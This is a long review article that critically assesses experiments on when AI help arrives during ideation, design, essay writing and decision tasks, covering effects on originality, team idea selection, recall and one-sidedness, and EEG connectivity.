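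In both experiments, people with early access ended up closer to the model's ideas. Qin and colleagues treat this closeness as a loss of originality, but they didn't have anyone judge the quality of the arguments, and in the plastic experiment the people whose proposals were closest to GPT-4's suggestions got the best ratings. Anchoring on a good suggestion may be worthwhile for someone who needs one good proposal, but it could also make different people's proposals more alike. Fan and colleagues can't tell whether it did, because they measured how far each proposal was from the suggestions, not from the other proposals. Whether anchoring is worthwhile may also depend on how carefully people screen suggestions and how much time they have to do it.

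### Images, prompts and design students

AI-generated images can also cause fixation. In a 2024 experiment by Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues, people sketched ideas with the help of an image generator, with an ordinary image search or with no support. *Before the Prompt* (Polyak and Balkhyoor, 2026) reports that those who saw AI-generated images fixated more and produced fewer, less varied and less original sketches than either other group. Image generators have changed so much since then that the experiment is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of their effect on designers. It also compared kinds of support, not when people received it.

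Polyak and Balkhyoor suggest that the narrowing can begin before the model produces anything. To write a prompt, a person has to put a vague idea into words the model can use, and may settle on a conventional version because it is easy to describe. They predict that early prompting will make people more fluent in the short term but make their ideas more alike, especially among novices. They have not tested this, though a student in another study described something similar: "I had to converge my thinking process to make the GPT write something".

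That study, *The hidden costs of AI-assisted ideation* (Krajcer, Schut and colleagues, 2026), followed 35 students on a user experience design course. Each had two weeks to develop three concepts without AI and then three more with ChatGPT 3.5, the free version at the time and a very weak model by the standards of late 2026. The sample is small, and it is partly self-selected because only these 35 of the course's 96 students handed in all the research materials.

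The students were less confident that their ideas were creative after using ChatGPT (a median of 3 out of 5, down from 4). They also reported less engagement, creative stimulation, flow and energy. They made fewer sketches and collages, and 30 of them asked the model for a detailed concept instead of using it to explore. Yet two professional designers, who did not know which concepts had involved ChatGPT, rated both sets about equally creative, with medians of 3.37 without it and 3.29 with it. With 35 students, the study could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, so it may have missed a modest gain or loss in quality.

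These students had three ideas of their own before they used the model, like the late group in Qin and colleagues' experiment, but their confidence still fell. One possible reason is that they had to produce three new concepts with ChatGPT, and many let it supply them, whereas Qin's participants could use the model to add to a list they had already started. The students may also have been tired. Everyone did the unaided work first, and a fourth, fifth and sixth concept for the same brief might have felt like a chore even without AI. Krajcer and colleagues chose the fixed order to keep ChatGPT's ideas out of the unaided work, and they acknowledge that it leaves this possibility open. A comparison group that developed all six concepts alone would have helped to show whether tiredness contributed to the fall in confidence.

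## Design teams with early or late access

Most people in the timing experiments so far worked alone and had little reason to discard ideas. A design team has to collect ideas, compare them, drop most of them and develop the rest. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Too Late to Prune*, argue that a team benefits from a language model's ideas if they arrive before the team chooses which ideas to keep, and gains little from them afterwards.

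### Five schedules of access

In February and March 2026, the researchers ran an experiment with 444 students at a Chinese university, in 148 teams of three. Each team had 40 minutes to design one or more products combining two everyday things, such as shoes and a map. Teams spent the first 15 minutes collecting as many ideas as possible (the search stage), the next 15 choosing the best and developing them (the selection stage), and the last 10 checking and submitting their proposals. Team members sat apart and could talk only by text chat.

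The AI assistant ran on DeepSeek V3.2, a weaker model than the best of late 2026. It answered only the team member who had asked, so teammates saw its ideas only if that person shared them. Some teams had it during search only (early access) and others during selection only (late access). The remaining teams had it throughout, had no access, or had it during search with a warning against overreliance. Early and late teams made a similar number of queries, 14.9 and 13.8 per team.

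Four raters then scored every proposal, mainly on seven-point scales, without knowing which schedule the team had followed. Originality made up 70 per cent of the score, and the rest came from level of detail and fit with users' needs.

| AI access | Average rating | Ideas written down before selection | Team's own ideas among them | Proposals submitted | Submitted text that predated selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
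| Early | 4.88 | 19.8 | 1.3 | 2.87 | 71% |
| Early, with warning | 4.71 | 13.6 | 1.3 | 2.24 | 51% |
| Throughout | 4.87 | 12.5 | 1.8 | 2.50 | 32% |
| Late | 4.52 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.63 | 5% |
| None | 4.39 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 2.10 | 22% |

Early teams scored 0.36 points higher than late teams (g = 0.62, p = 0.018) and 0.49 points higher than teams without AI (g = 0.83). Late teams scored only 0.13 points higher than teams without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). Teams that had the assistant throughout did as well as early teams, so having it during selection apparently did not lower their scores.

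Early access made the pool of ideas about five times larger, but teams wrote down only 1.3 ideas of their own, compared with 3.9 without AI. The count comes from members' drafts, so it leaves out ideas they only discussed. *Simply Incorporating Generative AI into Groups Is Not Enough* (2025) reports a similar drop in people's own ideas when groups of three brainstormed with AI, and no significant change in quality, though it had only 24 participants. In the larger experiment, teams with early access seem to have done less of the idea generation themselves and still produced better-rated work. Huang and colleagues did not give the students a later task without AI, so nobody knows whether those who came up with fewer ideas also learned less.

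The timing effect is plausible but not certain. All four raters scored early teams above late ones, but they agreed only modestly (their average had a reliability of 0.44, where 1 is perfect). The p-value was 0.048 after the correction for multiple comparisons that the researchers had chosen in advance, but 0.086 and 0.107 after two stricter corrections. Ten language models that scored the same proposals also rated AI-assisted teams higher, but their scores showed no difference between early and late access.

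### A model of early and late ideas

Huang and colleagues explain the result with a mathematical model. When an idea arrives during search, the team has to compare it with its other ideas to choose the final proposals. The team can also compare an idea that arrives during selection, but this takes time it could spend developing its proposals, which is especially valuable near the deadline. A team that expects credit for every extra proposal will therefore keep a late idea without comparing it.

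In the model, a team has n ideas of its own and keeps the best k. During search, the assistant can supply more ideas, bringing the total to n + a. If it arrives during selection instead, the team keeps r of its ideas without comparing them. M_k(N) is the expected average quality of the best k ideas out of N, and μ is the average quality of all ideas, assumed to be the same for people and AI. The team has a fixed amount of development effort, B, and AI help during selection adds β. A proposal that receives effort e improves by h(e), with diminishing returns.

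The expected difference in average quality between early access (Q_E) and late access (Q_L) is then the sum of three terms:

Q_E − Q_L = [M_k(n + a) − M_k(n)] + [r / (k + r)] × [M_k(n) − μ] + [h(B / k) − h((B + β) / (k + r))]

The first term is the benefit of choosing from a larger pool. The second is the loss from mixing unscreened ideas with the chosen ones, and the third is the loss from spreading development effort over more proposals. The third term can be negative if the assistant helps enough with development.

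An invented example gives a sense of the sizes. Suppose idea quality follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A team with four ideas keeps the best three, whose average quality is about 0.34. If the assistant adds 16 ideas during search, the best three of the 20 average about 1.47. If it arrives during selection instead, and the team adds two unscreened ideas of average quality to its original three, the average falls to about 0.21:

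(3 × 0.34 + 2 × 0) / 5 ≈ 0.21

Before any development, early access is ahead by 1.26, and about nine-tenths of that lead comes from the larger pool. The late team also has to divide 15 minutes of work among five proposals instead of three, so each gets three minutes rather than five. If the assistant added the equivalent of ten minutes' work, each would get five minutes and the third term would be zero.

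### How well the model fits the teams

A larger pool of ideas could be enough to explain the result. Huang and colleagues put the observed pool sizes into the model and assumed that teams kept the best two ideas. The model predicted that early teams would score 0.46 points above teams without AI, close to the actual difference of 0.49.

But that prediction assumes teams can identify their best ideas, which is doubtful. *Effects of Problem Scope and Creativity Instructions on Idea Generation and Selection*, by Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe, notes that people who generate more ideas generate more good ones, but that earlier research found no link between the number of ideas people generate and the quality of those they select. If teams choose almost at random, having 20 ideas to choose from is hardly better than having four.

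The results of the teams with AI throughout are also hard to explain this way. Only 32 per cent of their submitted text predated selection, yet their ratings matched those of teams with early access. Some of the later text probably developed earlier ideas, since they asked the AI to do this in about half of their queries during selection. But most of the text the raters read had not gone through the comparison that is supposed to improve early ideas.

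There is little evidence for the second term, the loss from adding unscreened ideas. Late teams mostly replaced their earlier ideas instead of adding to them. Only 11 per cent of the ideas they wrote down before selection reappeared in their submissions, compared with 32 per cent for teams without AI. If the discarded ideas had been the better ones, late teams should have scored lower. But they did not score below teams without AI, and proposals made up mostly of text from before selection scored about the same as other proposals.

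The third term is not much better supported. Teams with late access wrote more proposals than teams without AI, yet their proposals were also slightly more detailed (p = 0.067). The assistant's help with developing them apparently made up for the extra work.

A simpler explanation is that early teams had more time to work with the AI's ideas. They had 25 minutes left when their access ended, while late teams had ten. Both groups used the same model for the same length of time, but its instructions differed. During search, it was told to offer as many ideas as possible, and during selection, to help refine, evaluate and screen them.

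### More proposals from late teams

Late teams submitted 73 per cent more proposals than teams without AI, partly because they used the assistant to look for new ideas when they were supposed to be choosing. In that stage, 29 per cent of their queries were for new ideas, compared with 11 per cent for teams that had the assistant throughout. Part of the gap may come from late teams trying out an unfamiliar tool, but a gap remained (21 against 9 per cent) when the researchers left out each team's first three queries in that stage.

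Late teams also checked the assistant's output less as a group. About 10 per cent of its ideas went into their submissions without appearing in the team chat, compared with 4 per cent for early teams. Some of this gap is expected, because people who ask for help with the final wording have less to discuss. The gap was smaller but still statistically significant when the researchers compared similar kinds of request (p = 0.046). Teams with AI throughout put just as much undiscussed material from the selection stage into their submissions (11 per cent) and got high ratings, so what looks like overreliance may not be. The person who asked the assistant may have checked its output carefully alone.

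The instructions may also have encouraged late teams to keep extra ideas. Huang and colleagues told all teams that experts would judge mainly creativity and feasibility, and quantity to a lesser extent, and the ten best teams won a bonus. But the main result uses each team's average rating, which gives no credit for quantity. Adding 0.1 points to a team's score for each proposal puts late teams significantly ahead of teams without AI (p = 0.043), and at 0.46 points per proposal they match early teams.

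Late access also looks useful when teams are judged only by their best proposal. The best proposal from late teams scored 0.43 points higher than the best from teams without AI (p = 0.001) and 0.22 points lower than the best from early teams (p = 0.055). A team that submits more proposals has more chances of a good one, so this doesn't show that the ideas were better. But a company that plans to build only one product may not mind some weaker proposals, provided it can tell which is best.

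### The warning against overreliance

In the teams with a warning, every answer from the assistant ended with a statement in bold italics. It called AI "only an initial reference point", said that its output might be inaccurate or incomplete, and encouraged members to discuss the ideas with their team.

On average, 47 per cent of the sentences that warned teams submitted closely matched the assistant's output, compared with 65 per cent for early-access teams without the warning (p = 0.020). Warned teams also asked the assistant fewer questions (12.5 per team, compared with 14.9), though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Both groups asked similar kinds of questions, about half of them requests for new ideas.

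The warning did not visibly lead to more thinking while teams searched for ideas. Warned teams wrote down 1.3 ideas of their own, the same as unwarned teams, and shared the same proportion of the assistant's ideas in the chat (28 per cent), even though they had been encouraged to discuss them. They had fewer ideas from the AI to choose from and submitted fewer proposals. They may have put more thought into the final text, since less of it matched the assistant's wording, but the researchers did not measure effort.

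Ratings were 0.17 points lower with the warning, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.30). Huang and colleagues conclude that the warning reduced reliance without changing quality. But the experiment is too small to show that quality was unaffected. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.49 points, which would cancel the whole benefit of early access, to a gain of 0.15.

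The experiment also doesn't show whether the warning reduced overreliance in particular or reliance in general. Among teams on the same schedule, those that used more AI text tended to get higher ratings, so the text that warned teams left out may have been worth using. This is only a correlation, because teams chose how much AI text to use. The researchers planted no bad suggestions, so they can't tell whether the warning made teams more selective. Huang and colleagues suggest that the warning had little to improve because early teams already compared their ideas during selection. A warning might do more for late teams, which more often used AI output without discussing it, but the experiment did not give late teams a warning.

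### Novice and expert designers

Whether AI helps late in the work may also depend on people's skill. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process*, asked 192 students to design a poster promoting a rural Chinese county. The 84 design majors counted as experts and the others as novices. Everyone first sketched ideas for about ten minutes, then spent about 27 minutes turning their preferred idea into a finished poster. Some had an AI image generator for the ideas stage, some for the finishing stage, some for both and some for neither. The generator was Stable Diffusion V1.1, which is very old by the standards of late 2026.

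Three professional designers rated the work after each stage. Novices and experts both produced more novel, relevant and complex drafts when they used AI in the ideas stage. The ratings may partly reflect polish, because a generated image can look more developed than a quick sketch. People also took four to eight minutes longer on average when they used AI at this stage, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

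In the finishing stage, AI improved novices' posters on all three measures. Experts with AI spent 57 per cent more time than experts without it but showed no significant improvement. Their estimated gains were also positive, but smaller and less certain, so the lack of a significant improvement doesn't prove that they gained less than novices. When Hou and colleagues compared the two groups' gains directly, only the difference in complexity was statistically significant.

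A repeat of the experiment used 120 professional designers and a much better image generator, Midjourney V6.1. The designers made an advertisement for a farm product. AI again improved the drafts, and using it only in the finishing stage added about 15 minutes without a significant gain in quality. Adding the estimates for the two stages suggests that the finished work of professionals who used AI only for ideas scored about 1.6 points higher on novelty, on a seven-point scale, than the work of those without AI. For those who used it only for finishing, the gain was about 0.9 points. AI therefore helped more when used early, as it did for the product-design teams.

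Hou and colleagues attribute the extra time to expertise fixation, experienced people's tendency to stick with methods that have worked before. In earlier studies, chess experts often played a familiar five-move solution and overlooked a shorter one. An image generator works very differently from a designer, and the professionals reported that using it for finishing disrupted their normal routine. Professionals who used it this way also made more changes to their work (16.3 on average, compared with 13.0 without AI).

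But designers who make more changes are not necessarily fixated. A designer might keep changing a generated image because they are attached to a familiar method, or because the image has real flaws that a novice wouldn't notice. If the flaws are real, the extra time reflects careful checking, which is the opposite of overreliance. Novices finished as quickly with AI as without it, and the study can't show whether they checked the images as carefully. Neither experiment had a later task without AI, so neither can show whether the novices learned anything about design from the help.

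### Engineering teams and catapults

In a small study of engineering teams, those without AI did better. Tsakalerou, Akhmadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted design synthesis and human creativity in engineering education*, gave teams 45 minutes to build a tabletop catapult from craft sticks, rubber bands and a plastic spoon. It had to throw a marble at least 50 centimetres. Seven teams had ChatGPT-4 throughout, and five had no language model but could use sites such as Wikipedia and YouTube.

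All five teams without AI said their catapult worked well, compared with two of the seven teams with AI (p = 0.051). Three of the five had considered at least three designs, while none of the AI teams had (p = 0.073). This is odd because the AI teams had a ready-made prompt asking ChatGPT for three different concepts. The AI teams may have counted only designs they took seriously, or settled on the first one that looked workable.

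None of the differences was statistically significant, although the paper says at one point that teams without AI "significantly outperformed" the others. The teams also rated their own designs, so a modest team could have rated its catapult lower than a boastful team rated an equally good one. The number of teams is unclear because the paper mentions eight in one place and twelve in another. The participants, who included students, lecturers and industry mentors, formed their own teams and then drew envelopes to decide which teams would have AI.

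Tsakalerou and colleagues suggest that using AI led teams to settle on a design too early and that the teams may have offloaded some of their thinking. They did not measure offloading, and their observations suggest a simpler explanation. The AI teams spent much of their time writing prompts, reading the answers and working out how to build the suggested designs from the available materials. The other teams started building straight away and had more time to test. A catapult design, unlike a written product idea, needs testing because it is hard to judge until someone fires the catapult. AI ideas may therefore help less in work where people learn more from building and testing than from discussion.

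### Selection or elapsed time

Huang and colleagues argue that studies of timing seem to disagree because researchers measure it by the clock, rather than by whether the AI's ideas arrive before or after people choose an idea. Qin and colleagues favoured later access, but their participants never reached a separate selection stage, so both groups had early access by this measure. Huang and colleagues attribute that result to fixation. In the poster experiments, AI helped before people chose an idea and slowed experts down afterwards.

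The studies may not conflict, so this explanation may be unnecessary. Qin and colleagues counted arguments and measured their similarity to the model's, but nobody rated their quality. The product-design teams with early access also relied heavily on the AI's ideas and wrote down fewer of their own, yet raters preferred their work. Early access could easily reduce people's own contribution while improving the finished product.

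The poster experiments only partly fit the account. Students with AI tried two or three ideas in the first stage instead of one or two, and most people kept a single idea with or without AI. So the benefit of early help can't have come mainly from choosing among a large pool of ideas. Novices also benefited from AI after they had chosen an idea.

The product-design experiment cannot separate selection from elapsed time either, because every team began selecting ideas after 15 minutes. Huang and colleagues point out that teams with late access and teams with access throughout used the assistant differently during the same minutes, which elapsed time alone does not explain. But the teams with access throughout also had the assistant at the start, so their high ratings fit equally well with the theory that the early minutes matter. A better test would give every team the assistant from minute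 10 to minute 20, and have half of the teams choose their ideas at minute 10 and the other half at minute 20. If selection is what matters, only the teams that choose later should benefit much.

*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) instead recommends that people do most of the thinking in the early stages, with AI checking facts and hinting at areas to explore. AI should supply ideas only when a group runs out of them, gets fixated or falls silent for a long time. This resembles the older finding that examples help most when people are stuck, regardless of how much time has passed or whether they have reached a selection stage.

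The time available may also matter. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, found that having a language model from the start improved people's reasoned essays under a ten-minute limit and worsened them under a 30-minute limit. Everyone worked alone, with no separate selection stage, so the order of search and selection is unlikely to explain why the effect reversed.

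## Reasoned essays under short and long deadlines

Most experiments on the timing of AI access give everyone the same deadline. Zhi and colleagues also varied the deadline, which let them test whether early access helps people in a hurry and hinders people who have time to think.

Researchers asked 393 online workers in the US to imagine that they sat on a city council. A company had contaminated the local water and was offering a settlement if the city dropped its lawsuits and gave up future claims. Each participant had to accept or reject the offer and explain the decision in an essay, using seven documents that partly contradicted each other. These included a government brochure on the chemical, a leaked estimate of the clean-up costs, a campaign group's pamphlet, and an irrelevant interview with the company's founder on his 90th birthday.

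People in a pilot study had taken about 20 minutes without a deadline, so the researchers set one deadline at 10 minutes and the other at 30. They randomly assigned people to have a chatbot for the first third of the time (early access), the last third (late access), throughout, or not at all. With the 30-minute deadline, early and late users both had the chatbot for 10 minutes and worked without it for 20. The chatbot could answer questions about all seven documents and ran on GPT-4o, which is much weaker than the models of late 2026.

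### Scoring the essays

An essay earned a point for each valid argument, meaning one on a list of all the arguments the documents support. It also earned a point for each reference to a document and each comment on whether a source could be trusted, and lost a point for each fabrication, writing error or repeated argument. For example, an essay with four valid arguments, two references to documents, one comment questioning the campaign group's motives, one writing error and one repeated argument would score 4 + 2 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 5.

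A language model marked the essays. One of the researchers also marked 100 participants' essays by hand and agreed with the model 94.7 per cent of the time on whether a given argument was present. High agreement is easy to reach when most essays lack most arguments, but it was still good after correcting for chance (a kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect). A bigger limitation is that the score depends on how many arguments an essay covers, so an essay with five weak arguments scores higher than an essay with one decisive argument. The score also doesn't take into account whether the participant made the better decision.

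The researchers also measured one-sidedness, which psychologists call myside bias, as the difference between the numbers of valid arguments for and against the offer. Participants then summarised as many of the documents as they could from memory, earning one point for each correct summary and half a point for each partly correct one.

| Deadline | Chatbot access | Essay score | Valid arguments | One-sidedness | Recall (out of 7) |
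|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Early | 3.80 | 3.72 | 3.13 | 1.96 |
| 10 minutes | Throughout | 3.49 | 3.26 | 2.63 | 1.85 |
| 10 minutes | Late | 1.86 | 2.58 | 2.03 | 1.94 |
| 10 minutes | None | 2.75 | 3.03 | 2.49 | 2.11 |
| 30 minutes | Early | 4.51 | 4.56 | 3.79 | 2.23 |
| 30 minutes | Throughout | 4.71 | 4.42 | 3.34 | 2.03 |
| 30 minutes | Late | 5.77 | 5.25 | 3.42 | 2.56 |
| 30 minutes | None | 5.76 | 5.12 | 4.41 | 2.99 |

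### The reversal in essay scores

People who had the chatbot from the start scored highest with a 10-minute deadline and lowest with a 30-minute one. The main evidence for this reversal is an interaction test showing that the effect of chatbot access depended on the deadline (F(3, 381) = 6.39, p < 0.001). Early users scored 1.94 points higher than late users with the short deadline and 1.26 points lower with the long one.

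The comparisons within each deadline are weaker. With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start scored significantly higher than late users, but not significantly higher than people without AI. With 30 minutes, no two groups differed significantly. The researchers write in the abstract that access from the start "impaired" performance when people had enough time, but in the results section they more cautiously describe a trend. The 1.25-point gap between early users and people without AI is about twice its standard error, which would usually be significant in an experiment with only two groups. But this experiment had four groups, and so six pairs to compare, and the researchers corrected for the greater chance that one pair would differ by luck.

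People who started without AI gained the most from the longer deadline. Those who never had AI scored 3.01 points higher with 30 minutes than with 10, and late users scored 3.91 points higher (p < 0.001 for both). People who had the chatbot throughout gained 1.22 points, and early users gained 0.71, about the size of the standard error.

Late users gained so much partly because they did so badly with 10 minutes. The chatbot opened when they had just over three minutes left, and they added an average of 0.68 arguments after that. Of these users, 38 per cent said they had barely used the chatbot or had avoided it. Their average score was lower than their average number of valid arguments, so they lost more points for errors, repetition and fabrication than they earned for citing and assessing sources. Some may have put off work because they knew help was coming.

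Early access isn't always a disadvantage when the deadline is long. The product-design teams that did well with early access had 40 minutes, though their raters looked mainly for originality rather than arguments drawn from documents.

### Memory for the documents

With 30 minutes, having the chatbot throughout also lowered average recall to 2.03 out of 7, compared with 2.99 for people without AI (p < 0.05). Early users averaged 2.23, but their difference from people without AI fell short of the usual significance threshold (p < 0.1). With 10 minutes, recall was low in every group and did not differ significantly between them. The researchers reported that access and the deadline each affected recall, but they reported no interaction between the two, so the evidence for a reversal applies only to the essays.

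With the longer deadline, people who had the chatbot throughout were also worse at judging which documents to trust, getting 34 per cent right compared with 44 per cent for people without AI. Zhi and colleagues advise caution because the effect was small. The timing of access did not significantly affect how well people answered true-or-false questions about facts in the documents.

### Few new arguments and less rereading

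To find out why extra time helped some people so little, the researchers compared the arguments in each essay with those in the chatbot's answers to the same person. With 30 minutes instead of 10, people without AI made 2.10 more arguments. Late users made 1.80 more arguments that the chatbot had not given them, but early users made only 0.28 more and people with the chatbot throughout made 0.07 more.

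Part of this difference comes from how the researchers counted arguments. People who had the chatbot throughout saw 6.73 valid arguments in its answers when they had 30 minutes, up from 3.52 when they had 10. The more arguments a chatbot lists, the fewer can count as the writer's own, even if the writer thought of some independently. Comparing early and late users is fairer, because the longer deadline exposed both groups to a similar number of additional arguments (1.44 and 1.37). Early users still added far fewer of their own than late users, although they had 20 minutes alone after the chatbot closed.

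People who started with the chatbot also went back to the documents less. With 30 minutes, those who had it throughout opened an average of 2.42 different documents while writing, compared with 3.63 for people without AI. Zhi and Lee (2026), in *Combining Structured Tasks and Behavioral Logs for Measuring AI's Impact on Cognition*, acknowledge that someone who opens few documents while writing may be anchored to the chatbot's account or may simply have read carefully beforehand. The low recall scores make careful reading less likely. But people who still had the chatbot could ask it about a document instead of reopening the document.

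Few people seem to have had the chatbot write their whole essay. At most 15 per cent of any group pasted in its text, and people who had 30 minutes and started with the chatbot most often said they used it to check or clarify points in the documents. In that group, 14 per cent pasted text but 23.5 per cent said they put the chatbot's text directly into their essays, so some presumably retyped it, and the pasting figures probably miss some copying.

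Zhi and colleagues conclude that using a model only for orientation can anchor later thinking, much as an early example can cause fixation. A simpler explanation fits the data about as well. People who relied on summaries may have known the documents less well and so had less material for new arguments. A tool could present several views of the evidence if anchoring is the problem, but it would do better to send people to the documents if they are reading too little.

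Motivation may also have mattered. Participants received a flat fee and the full time whether or not they needed it, so anyone with a decent essay after ten minutes had little reason to improve it.

### Arguments for the other side

With 30 minutes, late access made essays less one-sided without reducing the number of arguments, which unaided work did not achieve. Late users and people without AI made about the same number of valid arguments, but late users had a one-sidedness score of 3.42, compared with 4.41 for people without AI (p < 0.05). If every valid argument counts either for or against the offer, these figures also give the average number of arguments on the side the writer favoured less:

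Late access: (5.25 − 3.42) / 2 ≈ 0.9

No AI: (5.12 − 4.41) / 2 ≈ 0.4

People who had the chatbot throughout also had a significantly lower one-sidedness score than people without AI, but mostly because they made fewer arguments for their preferred side. They made about 0.5 arguments for the other side on average. With the short deadline, that average was about 0.3 in all four groups, with or without AI.

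Zhi and colleagues suggest that long periods of independent work can entrench one-sided reasoning, because one-sidedness among people without AI rose from 2.49 with 10 minutes to 4.41 with 30 minutes. But people given 30 minutes also made more arguments, and the imbalance as a share of all their arguments barely changed, from 82 to 86 per cent.

Of the 48 participants who had 30 minutes and got access to the chatbot late, 15 made their essays less one-sided once they could use it, according to the logs. Eight of the 15 had argued only against the offer, and they added an average of 2.22 arguments for it that also appeared in the chatbot's answers. One participant had already decided and written the essay before asking the chatbot whether the city should accept. The chatbot listed pros and cons, and the participant added a sentence on the benefits of accepting that closely followed its wording.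 The participant said the aim was "to strengthen my argument".

A lower score doesn't prove that the writer reconsidered anything, because an opposing argument counts whether the writer weighed it or just inserted it. Readers still see both sides.

### Time pressure in other tasks

Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) found no sign that people relied more on AI under time pressure. They gave 485 people short puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong, along with an assistant running on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. Some people had 30 seconds per puzzle, and the rest had no time limit.

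The time limit cut accuracy on a puzzle without AI from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. People did not consult the assistant more often under time pressure (49.9 per cent of the other puzzles, compared with 53.9 per cent without a time limit). When they consulted it, they followed wrong answers about as often (72.3 and 74.6 per cent). Under time pressure, regular users of the assistant got 71.3 per cent of puzzles right when it was correct and 12.1 per cent when it was wrong. In testing, the researchers found no case where the essay chatbot misrepresented a document. A less reliable chatbot might not have helped people with a 10-minute deadline.

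*AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* describes a similar experiment that found no clear benefit from AI, with or without a time limit. The 348 participants, who all had experience of business strategy, watched pitch videos from two start-ups, listed the pros and cons of each, and predicted which would do better. Without a time limit, 65.9 per cent of those using GPT-4o chose correctly, compared with 62.1 per cent of those without it. With three minutes per start-up, the figures were 64.8 and 54.3 per cent.

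AI's advantage looks larger under time pressure, as in the essay experiment, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Each group had 71 to 105 people, who each made one choice, so the experiment could easily miss a real gap of ten points. It also had no group with late access to AI. People who used AI considered more kinds of factors (r = 0.45) but did not predict significantly better, so an essay that scores higher for covering more arguments may not reflect a better decision.

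### Self-assessment

After the essay task, participants rated their own critical thinking. People who had 30 minutes rated themselves higher than people who had 10, but the ratings did not differ significantly by when people had the chatbot, or whether they had it at all. Zhi and Lee conclude that participants could not perceive the chatbot's effects on their thinking. This matters for other research on the subject because earlier studies relied mainly on self-reports, as Zhi explains in an interview with Fu in *presenting at CHI*.

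The questionnaire may partly explain this. People rated how far they agreed with general statements about their critical thinking, not how good their essay was or how much they remembered. Someone could truthfully say they examine the logic of arguments and still have missed half the arguments in the documents.

People also misjudge their performance when researchers ask about it more directly. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises two studies in which 246 and 452 people solved problems like those in the US law school admission test. In the first, help from a language model raised scores by about three points, but people overestimated their scores by about four.

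In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, the assistant was wrong about half the time. People who could use it got roughly 51 per cent of the puzzles right, compared with 46 per cent for people without it, yet their confidence was 11.7 percentage points higher. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the assistant gave more wrong answers.

People may underestimate how much they will use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people said they would use it for 33 per cent of a set of tasks, but people who had the option used it for 47 per cent. For easy versions of the tasks, the figures were 20 and 38 per cent. Writers who intend to work alone first may therefore turn to a model sooner than they planned.

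## Brain recordings of essay writers

Participants in Zhi and colleagues' essay experiment could not tell how the chatbot had affected their thinking, so a measure that doesn't rely on self-reports would help. For *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays and found weaker connectivity in those who used ChatGPT. The study does not show that ChatGPT damages the brain, though many readers took it as evidence of that.

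The researchers released the paper in June 2025 as a preprint, before peer review, and *PAUSE* (2026) still cited it as a preprint in September 2026. In a January 2026 commentary, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) questioned its statistics and much of its interpretation. Their page references match the June version, but a Chinese preprint index dates the paper to 31 December 2025, which suggests a revised version exists.

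The participants were 18 to 39 years old and came from five universities around Boston. The researchers randomly assigned 18 of them to use only ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o. Another 18 could use any website but no language model, and the last 18 had no help. In each of three sessions over four months, everyone had 20 minutes to write an essay on a question from the SAT, a US college admission test. One question was whether people should always think before they speak.

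Only 18 people returned for a fourth session. The nine who had used ChatGPT before now wrote unaided, and the nine who had written unaided now used ChatGPT.

### What the recordings measure

Each participant wore a headset with 32 electrodes that recorded the voltage on the scalp 500 times a second. Each electrode picks up the combined activity of a vast number of nerve cells, blurred by the skull. Software separates the signal into frequency bands: delta (up to 4 waves a second), theta (4 to 8), alpha (8 to 12) and beta (12 to 30). Researchers often link theta to working memory and alpha to attention turned inwards, but every band appears in many kinds of mental activity.

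Kosmyna and colleagues analysed the connections between electrodes, not the strength of the waves. For each pair, they fitted a model that predicts the signal at one electrode from the recent past of both. They then combined two quantities at each frequency:

connectivity from A to B = directed influence of A on B × coherence of A and B

Directed influence is the share of the signal at B that the model traces to A. Coherence is how closely the two signals rise and fall together. If the voltage at the back of the head regularly rises a few milliseconds before the voltage at the front, the link from back to front gets a high score, while the reverse link may get a low one.

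A high connectivity score doesn't prove that one part of the brain is sending information to another. A third region may be driving both, and the researchers modelled only two electrodes at a time. The score also can't show how well someone is thinking. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, Kosmyna says that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad. It may mean that a person is more engaged, or that they are thinking inefficiently or feeling overwhelmed.

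### Connectivity with and without help

Over the first three sessions, 79 links in the alpha band were significantly stronger in the unaided group and 42 were stronger in the ChatGPT group. The counts were 65 and 29 for theta, and 78 and 31 for delta. Kosmyna and colleagues conclude that unaided writers drew more on memory, planning and attention, while ChatGPT users offloaded some of that work.

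This is plausible, but ChatGPT users were also writing prompts and reading answers, which alone would change the recordings. Stanković and colleagues add that the difference could reflect shifts in attention, a change of strategy or lower motivation.

They also object to treating the counts as a measure of overall activity. A link counts if it is significantly stronger in one group than in the other, no matter how large the difference is. If 79 links are slightly stronger in one group and 42 are much stronger in the other, the second group may have more total connectivity. They note that in the beta band, counting links favours the ChatGPT group.

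Another problem is the number of comparisons. With 32 electrodes there are nearly 1,000 possible links in each band, so if the groups did not differ, about 50 would still pass the usual threshold of p < 0.05 by chance. The paper mentions a correction for this "when multiple comparisons were involved", but Stanković and colleagues could not tell which tests it covered.

Whether the researchers corrected for the number of tests matters a great deal for the search group. Comparing it with the unaided group produced only 26 significant links in theta and 22 in delta. These links are probably real if the researchers corrected every test, but if they didn't, chance alone would be expected to produce more. The comparison between ChatGPT and unaided writing depends less on correction, because it produced about twice as many links as expected by chance. Even that excess could be due to chance, though,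 because nearby electrodes record similar signals and false positives therefore tend to cluster.

The results for the slowest waves have a further weakness. The researchers analysed the recordings in one-second windows, but a single wave in their "low delta" range lasts 1.2 to 5 seconds. Windows too short to contain a whole wave make it hard to estimate how such waves interact.

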